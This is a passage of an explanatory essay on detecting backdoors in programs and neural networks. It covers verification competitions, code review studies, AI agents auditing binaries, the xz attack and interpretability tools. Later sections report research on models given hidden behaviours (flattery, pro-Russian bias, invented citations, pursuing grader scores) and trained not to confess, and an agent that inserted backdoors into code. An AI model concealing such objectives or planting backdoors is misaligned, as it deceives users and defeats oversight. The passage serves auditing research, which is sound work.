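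Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the exact statement in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. For a circuit c with n inputs, let #(c) be the number of its 2ⁿ input patterns that produce a 1. Let A be any set of natural numbers except the empty set and the set of all of them. Then deciding whether #(c) is in A is at least as hard as every problem in one of three classes: NP, coNP, or UP ⊕ coUP. The class coNP contains the problems in NP with "yes" and "no" swapped. UP contains the problems in NP that never have more than one solution, and coUP is its swapped version. Each problem in UP ⊕ coUP combines one from UP with one from coUP. Every such counting property is therefore UP-hard. They strengthen this to hardness for the larger class that allows up to any constant number of solutions. They also note that every such property is hard for NP or coNP if the translation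 between problems may use randomness.

To apply the theorem to the lender, an auditor can modify the loan circuit so that it outputs 1 only for improper approvals. The count is then 0 for the honest program and 3 for the original backdoored one. "No improper approvals" corresponds to A = {0}, which falls under the coNP case. A single example is short evidence that improper approvals exist, but no known kind of evidence that none exist stays short for every circuit.

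The theorem is weaker than Rice's because it covers only properties that depend on how many inputs produce a 1. A full analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits would be false. For example, "outputs 1 when all inputs are 0" is a semantic property of circuits, and a single run can check it. For programs in a Turing-complete language, the same property is undecidable because the run may never finish.

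### What verification tools achieve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 round of a yearly competition in which researchers compare network verifiers. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

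The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a refined form of the range tracking described in the previous section. If the ranges are too loose for an answer, it splits the problem, often by treating the two positions of one switch as separate cases, where the ranges are tighter. The problem is still NP-hard, and repeated splitting can produce exponentially many cases, but the method often finishes long before the worst case. The tool answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

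SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, looks for a counterexample and then tracks ranges without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole gap in proofs. Still, the result suggests that finding a counterexample to these questions is much easier than proving there is none.

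The 94% also depends heavily on the questions, which researchers choose partly to suit the tools. The table lists some of them.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve, safety checks for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around reworded sentences gets the right class |
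| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| ViT, small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | One image keeps its class if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | One image keeps its class under small changes |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | One image keeps its class under changes to between one and all pixel values |

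Even the largest network here is much smaller than a language model with billions of weights, but the narrow scope of the properties tested is a greater limitation. For the large image classifiers, the properties cover only small changes to a single image. A proof that one photograph of a road sign keeps its classification under such changes doesn't show what happens when somebody puts a sticker on the sign. An audit for backdoors needs a property that covers every possible input, like the one for cersyve, whose networks take at most six numbers as input.

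One benchmark uses the 3-SAT construction to make 100 networks from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have solutions, so that the organisers know the right answers and can test the verifiers for bugs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes 96 networks made in the same way. Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The computation needed for an exact answer therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on its behaviour, and an author could deliberately increase it.

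A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers treat its arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers. The organisers now rerun every counterexample with fixed software and accept only inputs that meet the stated conditions exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation.

### Verified software and proofs written by AI

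The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires on every input. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

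No network of practical size has a proof as complete as seL4's, but seL4 is also exceptional among programs. Nobody has verified Linux, which has tens of millions of lines. Network verifiers need less human labour, since they check each property automatically, often within minutes, whereas people spent years writing the seL4 proof.

Language models may reduce that labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked models to write code to formal specifications, with proofs that a checker would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, a general proof assistant. These tasks are much smaller than a kernel, and the results are a year old.

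Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months building Vibecheck, a network verification tool written by Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. It came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 answers, and the organisers recorded no incorrect ones. However, they can't check every answer as a proof checker would. They rerun counterexamples, but they accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another entrant produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for such claims as a longer-term goal.

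### Making code and networks easier to verify

Programmers can avoid writing many of the hard cases. *The Power of 10* (2006), by Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives rules for critical software that forbid recursion, require a fixed limit on almost every loop, and ban allocating memory after initialization. These rules make it much easier to establish that a program halts and how much memory it needs. A forward pass already meets all three restrictions. The rules don't remove NP-hardness, as the loop-free loan function shows, but they encourage code with a simple structure that analysis tools can use.

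Developers of networks can do something comparable during training. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on examples. Certified training also reduces the worst error that range tracking can't rule out, which makes the finished network easier to verify but less accurate. Among the image classifiers in the competition, one trained to withstand changes of 2/255 to each pixel value classifies 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove its answer correct and stable for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Even with certified training, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about six such networks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For one of the wider networks, it failed to settle 14%.

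An author can also send a binary with a proof that it complies with the recipient's published safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may touch. George Necula proposed this in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The author does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient only runs a small checker. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

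The nearest counterpart for networks comes from interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then compared 102 ways of proving how accurate they were. The most direct proof runs the model on every input. Shorter proofs replace some of those runs with an explanation of how the model finds the maximum. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, but small unexplained errors added up, which the researchers identify as a key challenge for the approach.

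These proofs guarantee average accuracy, which is too weak to find backdoors. The loan program with a 64-digit code makes three improper approvals among 2⁶⁶ applications, so a proof that it was 99.99% accurate would be correct but would not reveal the backdoor.

### The missing specification

A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. Agarwal's model case is sorting, because people can prove that an algorithm returns an ordered list for every admissible input. This statement is incomplete, since a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, which rules out every wrong list.

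Nobody can write down "never behaves maliciously" in this way. An assistant that emails a contract to an outside address may be following its user's instructions or leaking a secret, depending on what the user wanted. People who write specifications therefore substitute something they can define. For images, they use small changes to pixel values in place of all the changes a person would ignore.

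The safeNLP benchmark does the same for text. One of its classifiers detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The developers reworded each question, used a language model to convert every version into a list of numbers, and required the classifier to answer correctly everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. A verifier can prove this for a network with 4,000 weights. But the box may leave out rewordings the developers didn't think of, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

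The specification of seL4 describes what each kernel operation does, without defining malice. The C code has to match it, so a hidden operation would break the proof unless the specification included it. A bank could get similar protection for its loan rule, which fits on one line. It couldn't do the same for a spam filter, even a handwritten one, because nobody can state exactly which emails are spam. People usually train networks for tasks like this, whose rules they can't write themselves, so an auditor of weights will lack a specification more often than an auditor of programs. This depends on the task, though, and a network trained to sort numbers has the same short specification as a sorting program.

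## Reading source code and compiled binaries

Most programs have no formal specification, so people audit them by reading. A reviewer of the loan program can notice a variable called `has_override` and ask the lender what it is for without needing a definition of malice. How much an auditor can learn from reading depends largely on what the programmer wrote for human readers, most of which the processor doesn't need.

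### What a reviewer relies on

Names show what the programmer meant each part to do. Types state what kind of value a part accepts or returns, such as a whole number or a yes-or-no answer. Comments give reasons, and tests record what the program should do on chosen inputs. A compiler can check types and anyone can rerun the tests, but names and comments can be false without causing an error. If the lender's programmer renamed `has_override` to `is_renewal`, the exception would look routine, but the program would still approve the same 19 applications.

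Large programs also need modules. A module is a part of a program that the other parts should use only through a short list of functions, called its interface. David Parnas proposed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that each module should hide a design decision from the rest of the program, so that people could understand or change it separately. A lender might keep its approvals in a module like this:

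```
# approvals.py
_approved = set()

def decide(applicant_id, income_ok, debt_ok):
    if income_ok and debt_ok:
        _approved.add(applicant_id)

def is_approved(applicant_id):
    return applicant_id in _approved
```

Suppose this file is part of a 50,000-line banking system. An auditor who wants to know whether anybody can get a loan after failing a test can start with these few lines. The auditor also has to check the code that supplies `income_ok` and `debt_ok`, but can skip the parts that print letters, calculate interest or display the website.

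This shortcut works only if programmers elsewhere respect the boundary. In Python, the underscore at the start of `_approved` asks other programmers to leave the variable alone, but the language doesn't stop them. One line anywhere in the system could approve somebody improperly:

```
approvals._approved.add(applicant_id)
```

A search for `_approved` would find that line, but it would miss a version that builds the name from two pieces while the program runs. A Java compiler is stricter and rejects ordinary attempts to use another module's private variables. An operating system normally prevents one running program from writing to another's memory, but within a single C program, any part can overwrite the data of any other.

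Modularity is also a syntactic property. A programmer could put all 50,000 lines into one function without changing what the system does, but an auditor would then have no obvious place to start. Programmers divide code into modules so that other people, or they themselves, can work on it later.

### Experiments on names

In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find a logical defect in each of three 15-line functions. One function used full words as names, one three-letter abbreviations and one single letters. The developers found 0.78 defects a minute with words and about 0.65 with either of the other styles, a difference of 19%. For syntax errors such as missing semicolons, which a reader can spot without understanding the code, naming style made no significant difference.

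The researchers illustrate the effect with a login function that mistakenly compares the password with the stored username. A reader is more likely to notice the mistake in `password == user` than in `p == u1`.

The experiment probably understates how much a reviewer loses without names. Every function began with comments that explained what each letter or abbreviation stood for. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed to find a defect in three attempts, so the 19% describes only the speed of people who succeeded.

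Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, studied people reading obfuscated programs, which are rewritten to be harder to understand without changing what they do. They ran five experiments with 74 students on two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines each, a racing game and a chat client. The students worked from decompiled code, which a tool had reconstructed from the compiled program. Compiled Java normally keeps most names, so the researchers could give some students the original names and others random replacements.

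Some tasks tested comprehension, such as finding the code that counts laps. Others required a change, such as making the car's fuel last forever. Two of the experiments compared the original names with random ones:

| Students | Correct changes, original names | Correct changes, random names | Minutes per correct comprehension answer, original names | Minutes per correct comprehension answer, random names |
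|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's students | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 22 doctoral students | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.8 | 12.5 |

Students without the names took about 2.6 times as long to reach a correct comprehension answer, although the share of correct answers didn't fall significantly. They failed much more often when they had to change the program.

A third experiment tested opaque predicates, which are conditions whose value the obfuscator knows but a reader can't easily work out. The obfuscator uses them to guard fake branches that never run. This tripled the length of the programs, yet the students made 22 of 28 changes correctly, compared with 21 of 32 in the clear version. Correct changes took longer, 8.6 minutes instead of 5.6. Removing the names seems to have done more harm than adding thousands of lines of junk. The evidence is not conclusive, because when the last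 two experiments compared the techniques directly, most of the differences were insignificant, and students may not read code as professional attackers do.

### How many flaws reviewers find

Reviewers miss many flaws even when they have the full source. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, three of which the researchers had planted. Nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't reliably better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

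These developers knew they were looking for security flaws. In everyday review, people also consider whether a change works and fits the rest of the program. Reviewers find more security flaws when told what kind to look for, but an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor doesn't have that hint.

Records of everyday review can't show how many flaws nobody noticed. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) identified 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) analysed 135,560 review comments from the PHP programming language and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. They evidently know about many kinds of flaw, but the comments don't show what share of each kind they catch.

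### Reading a program without its source

Many programs reach their users only as binaries, stripped of comments and most names. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* that the compiler also rearranges the code to make it run faster. It may copy a function into every place that calls it, write out the steps of a loop one after another, and reorder instructions, which blurs the boundaries between modules.

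A disassembler can easily turn the bytes back into a list of processor instructions. A decompiler then tries to reconstruct something like the original source from that list, which is much harder. The decompiler uses placeholder names such as `FUN_00130550` and `local_148`, so its output resembles the loan program after we stripped its names, but with thousands of functions instead of one.

A compiled binary usually keeps a few useful labels. A program that calls a function in a separate library generally has to refer to it by name, and messages to the user remain as readable text. An auditor can use these to look for the places where the program runs commands, opens files or sends data, and then work backwards.

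Grabowski and colleagues tested whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled binaries. For their benchmark, BinaryAudit, they planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave the agents the binaries and free reverse engineering tools such as Ghidra, a decompiler. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and give the address of the function that contained it. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The researchers thought a skilled person would find these backdoors relatively easily, but they report no human results.

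In one of the successes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor within five minutes, partly because of a function's name. The researchers had modified a web server to run any command sent in an undocumented field of a web request. The model searched the server's files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the functions each file imported and saw that one library used `popen`, which runs commands. The call was in a function named `li_check_debug_header`, and the model treated the name and the call together as a sign of a backdoor.

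Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that looks just as obvious in the source. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to the computers on a network, so that it would run any command sent to it in a certain kind of message. The model found the function and the call that ran the command, but mistook them for dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. Checking where the command came from would have exposed the backdoor, but the model did not do so.

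False alarms are as much of a problem. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ties for the top score of 49% but reports backdoors in 17% of the clean binaries. At that rate, a company that scanned 1,000 clean programs would have to investigate 170 false alarms. A version of GPT-5.2 scored 46% with no false alarms, which is far more useful if the result holds up, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

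The benchmark may also overstate the models' ability, because their training data could have included the source of well-known programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) avoids this problem by using 262 programs written from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines. It finds that agents still struggle to reverse engineer binaries, although they have become good at finding security flaws in source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging, since its agents found a "non-trivial fraction" of the known vulnerabilities in 20 closed-source Windows components.

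A program's author can also obfuscate the binary before releasing it. In early 2026, a customer of the security company Quarkslab claimed that AI had made obfuscation pointless. Quarkslab gave AI agents a series of binaries with increasingly strong protection and asked them to recover hidden text. It judged the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong". Everyday obfuscation mostly delays analysis, as the renaming experiments also suggest, but cryptographers have designed forms with mathematical proofs of what they hide.

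### Two backdoors that the source didn't show

The malicious compiler mentioned earlier comes from Unix co-creator Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker changes a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds code that also accepts a password the attacker chose. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy.

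The attacker compiles this altered compiler once, installs the resulting binary and restores the original source. Anyone who later compiles the compiler's clean source with the installed binary gets another altered compiler. The backdoor now exists only in binaries, so reading the source of the compiler or the login program won't reveal it. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

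The trick works only if the altered compiler recognises the login program from its text. Whether a program behaves like the login program is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no compiler can recognise every possible version, and a thorough rewrite might escape the attack. An auditor can also check for the attack by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tests a modern counterpart, in which an AI coding agent repeatedly modifies itself to score better on a poisoned benchmark. By default, neither of the two models tested developed tools that added a backdoor to new code. But in a variant where the benchmark's tests required the backdoor, the best-scoring agent put it into 12 of 30 programs it wrote for new tasks.

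The most serious recent case involved xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021 and, over about two years, earned enough trust to become one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that contained a backdoor.

The project's public repository held the malicious machine code, hidden in files that looked like the damaged archives a compression project needs for its tests. The instructions that extracted it were in a build script that Jia Tan had added to the release packages but left out of the repository. Someone could have read every line of source in the repository without finding the step that activated the backdoor.

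The attack also exploited the habit of reviewing one module at a time. It targeted the SSH server, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. SSH doesn't need the xz library, but several Linux distributions had modified their SSH servers in a way that loaded it indirectly. Once loaded, the library replaced a function the server used to check login keys, so anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the machine. A reviewer of the SSH server's code would have had little reason to read a compression library.

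Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by accident and reported it on 29 March 2024. While measuring PostgreSQL's performance, he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both to the xz library and then found the build script. Most stable versions of Linux hadn't yet adopted the affected releases.

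Freund found the xz backdoor by running the program, then used the source and the release package to help explain what he had seen. Some tools automate the first step. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes one, Lily, which fuzzes software, meaning that it runs the software on many generated inputs. Across 63 backdoored changes and releases, Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of its runs on individual changes and 83% of its runs on full releases. However, a fuzzer generally has to generate the trigger by chance, and the xz backdoor accepted only commands signed with the attacker's key.

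### When AI writes faster than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which lets colleagues review it before it enters the program. AI tools have greatly increased the number of these requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its developers to double their output with AI.

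By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while humans approved about half without comment in both periods. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the change. Reviewers apparently gave as much careful attention as before, and the additional code got a quick approval or only an automated check.

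Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that this measure misses many defects. It reveals even less about backdoors, because a well-made backdoor causes no fault that would lead anyone to reverse the change.

Open-source projects vary widely in how they review AI-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub sample received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

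*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 large organisations, including many prominent AI developers. Another person had reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. But for people classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents may not explain all of the difference.

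AI-written code can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

AI reviewers may make up for some of the lost human attention. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws, said its system had found all of them. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years, although OpenSSL is among the most closely examined programs in the world. But Grabowski and colleagues note that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws partly because it was receiving so many worthless AI-generated ones. An AI reviewer can read far more code than a person can, but someone still has to judge what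 it reports.

In practice, code is reviewable if a reader can answer a narrow question about it without reading most of it. A bank with the source code for its loan system could probably find `has_override` in an afternoon if someone looked. The bank would still have to trust that no other part of the system bypassed the approvals module and that the binary it ran was built from that source. The source is most useful to someone who already has a suspicion, as Freund did, and can use it to trace a strange behaviour to the lines that cause it.

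## Reading trained weights: what takes the place of names and modules

A compiler starts from source code whose parts a programmer named and grouped into modules, and the binary keeps traces of those names and groupings. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples, and nobody names parts or groups them into modules during the process. The hand-written loan network had one row for the honest rule and another for the exception only because a person put them there.

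### Why trained weights come without labels

A hidden unit is one intermediate value, such as h1 in the loan network. Its position in the file can't serve as a label for an auditor, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping the first two rows of the loan network, together with their multipliers in the last row, produces a different file that computes the same function. The small network in Agarwal's experiment has 32 hidden units, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders without changing any output.

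Rescaling adds infinitely many more versions. If we double every number in the loan network's second row and halve the multiplier for h2 in the last row, h2 doubles but contributes exactly what it did before. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogue such symmetries in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* and note that many different sets of trained weights therefore correspond to the same function.

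When programmers reorder the functions in a source file, a name like `has_override` moves with its function. A unit in a neural network has no name, so an auditor who has worked out what unit 17 does in one network can't expect unit 17 to do the same in a network trained from another random start. Software that reads weights has the same difficulty. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) tested whether software could tell from an image classifier's weights which of 1,000 kinds of object it recognised. The right answer was among the software's top ten guesses 47% of the time, and 86% of the time after Atkinson added reordered copies of the classifiers to the training data.

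Reordering would be a minor nuisance if each unit had one job. Many units seem to have several, and the leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts overlap. Suppose part of a network that reads loan applicants' letters has two units, whose values can be negative, and has to keep track of three concepts:

| Letter mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
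|---|---|---|
| a farm | 2 | 0 |
| a divorce | −1 | 2 |
| a bankruptcy | −1 | −2 |

The next layer can recover all three:

```
farm       = max(0, 2*unit1)
divorce    = max(0, -unit1 + 2*unit2)
bankruptcy = max(0, -unit1 - 2*unit2)
```

A letter about a divorce gives a reading of 5 for divorce and 0 for the other two concepts, each of which works equally well alone. A letter about a farm and a divorce sets the units to 1 and 2, which still gives positive readings for both concepts, though weaker ones. If a letter mentions all three, their contributions cancel, both units are 0, and the network detects none of them. This works well if few letters mention all three. But somebody who inspects unit 1 will find that it reacts to farms, divorces and bankruptcies, and will find no single unit for divorce, which is split equally between the two.

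Training rewards correct predictions, so it does not discourage this arrangement. Packing three concepts into two units frees a unit for something else. If a programmer wrote code this way, colleagues would object that it was hard to read.

### Features and the circuits that connect them

Since single units don't correspond well to single meanings, researchers look for patterns that do in a network's activations, the values its units take on a particular input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features. Its first half turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding directions, each multiplied by its number. Researchers train it to rebuild activations accurately while using few directions at a time. In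 the letter example, a successful dictionary would contain the three rows of the table, and the autoencoder would turn the activation (−1, 2) into a list with 1 for the second direction and 0 for the other two.

The features have no names at first. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that unreadable directions would meet the training objective equally well, so a person or a language model has to label each feature after training by examining the texts that activate it most. Researchers then check whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in other text. This test can expose a wrong label, but a label can also pass by naming something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, and then fail when the data change.

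A dictionary isn't unique either. Suppose many letters come from divorced farmers. A dictionary with a fourth direction, (1, 2), can rebuild each of these letters exactly with one feature instead of two. Both dictionaries are accurate, and the larger one is sparser. An auditor who asks which concepts the network uses would get "farm" and "divorce" from the first dictionary and "divorced farmer" from the second. Decompilers have a milder version of this problem. Many source programs compile to the same binary, but a good decompilation accounts for every instruction, while a dictionary usually leaves part of the activation unexplained.

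An auditor can use features to see what a network represents, but also needs to know how the network gets from one feature to another. A circuit is a set of components and connections that produce some behaviour. An attribution graph traces the path from feature to feature for one prompt. The standard example, which Šekrst and Geld discuss at length, comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Lindsey's team asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

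This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong account of the path would probably have predicted the wrong answer. However, the researchers had to train a more readable substitute for the model to draw the graph, and the features belong to the substitute. The answer "Sacramento" did come from the original model, and Šekrst and Geld accept this as a partly independent check. The graph also covers only one prompt and took a good deal of human work.

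Larger descriptions soon become hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that one earlier method, which built circuits from dictionary features, needed thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. They find attribution graphs cleaner, but say these don't fully explain why a model attends to one word rather than another, and have to be redrawn for each prompt. Neither method measures what share of a model's whole behaviour researchers have explained. They can report only how well a circuit does on one task.

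That restriction matters for an audit. A common way to find a circuit is to delete components one after another, keeping only those the network needs to do the task correctly. Suppose an auditor does this to the hand-written loan network using a thousand real applications, none of which contains the code 1011. The value h2 is zero for every application, so the auditor deletes it. The remaining circuit, h1, is small and readable and reproduces all thousand decisions, but it omits the backdoor.

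Requiring the circuit to be right on every possible input would fix this, but finding the smallest such circuit is NP-hard. In the loan network built from a 3-SAT formula, an auditor can delete h2 without changing any decision only if the formula has no solution, so a method that always found the smallest correct circuit would also solve 3-SAT. Finding the code in a program that never has any effect is NP-hard too, but programmers tend to put such code where a reader can see it and ask why it is there.

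### Putting activations into words

A newer approach uses a language model, instead of a dictionary, to describe an activation in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

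They measure success by the fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their finished autoencoders, each for a single layer of the model, score between 0.6 and 0.8. The loan program is a reason for some caution about these scores. The lender's stated rule, used as a description of the backdoored program, is right about 61 of the 64 applications and scores 0.78 on the same scale applied to decisions, yet it omits the exception.

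The descriptions can also be false. For example, when a text is about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. The researchers therefore read the output for themes, and put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring words. They also tested some descriptions by editing them. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the line no longer ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

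The method has already helped researchers trace a bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An auditor might trace a bug through an ordinary program's source code in much the same way, but the researchers found the cause of this one in the training data rather than the weights.

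Šekrst and Geld object to treating such descriptions as explanations. They argue that reconstruction shows a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede part of this, saying that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The text stays in ordinary English because they first train the verbaliser on summaries and then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

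Experiments now support the objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble an auditor's work and tracked the scores over 500 rounds of training on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving while some of the scores fell, including the one for working out when a book was written. Evidently, a description can become less useful to an auditor even as it identifies an activation more accurately.

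Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, or the period of a book, first from the text and then from descriptions of its own activations on that text. Encouragingly, it did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had encoded but couldn't readily put into its answers. They may not help an auditor who has a better model much, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

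Another worry is that a verbaliser may paraphrase the text the model is reading and ignore the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives good evidence against the extreme version of this worry. It uses copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three copies read the same text, the verbaliser, trained only on the original model, gave three different answers, which paraphrase can't explain.

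### Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

None of this shows whether an auditor could find the answer without already knowing it. To test that, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and give it to people or AI agents who aren't told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that graded its answers. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

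Human trials are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer can't take the test again. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in only 13% of its attempts, and one weakness was that it tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that, on a version of this task, agents given descriptions of activations did better than agents without them and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

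*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models with 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations that display it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, and the method that also penalised confessions directly worked better. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

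| Extra tool | Needs the model's activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
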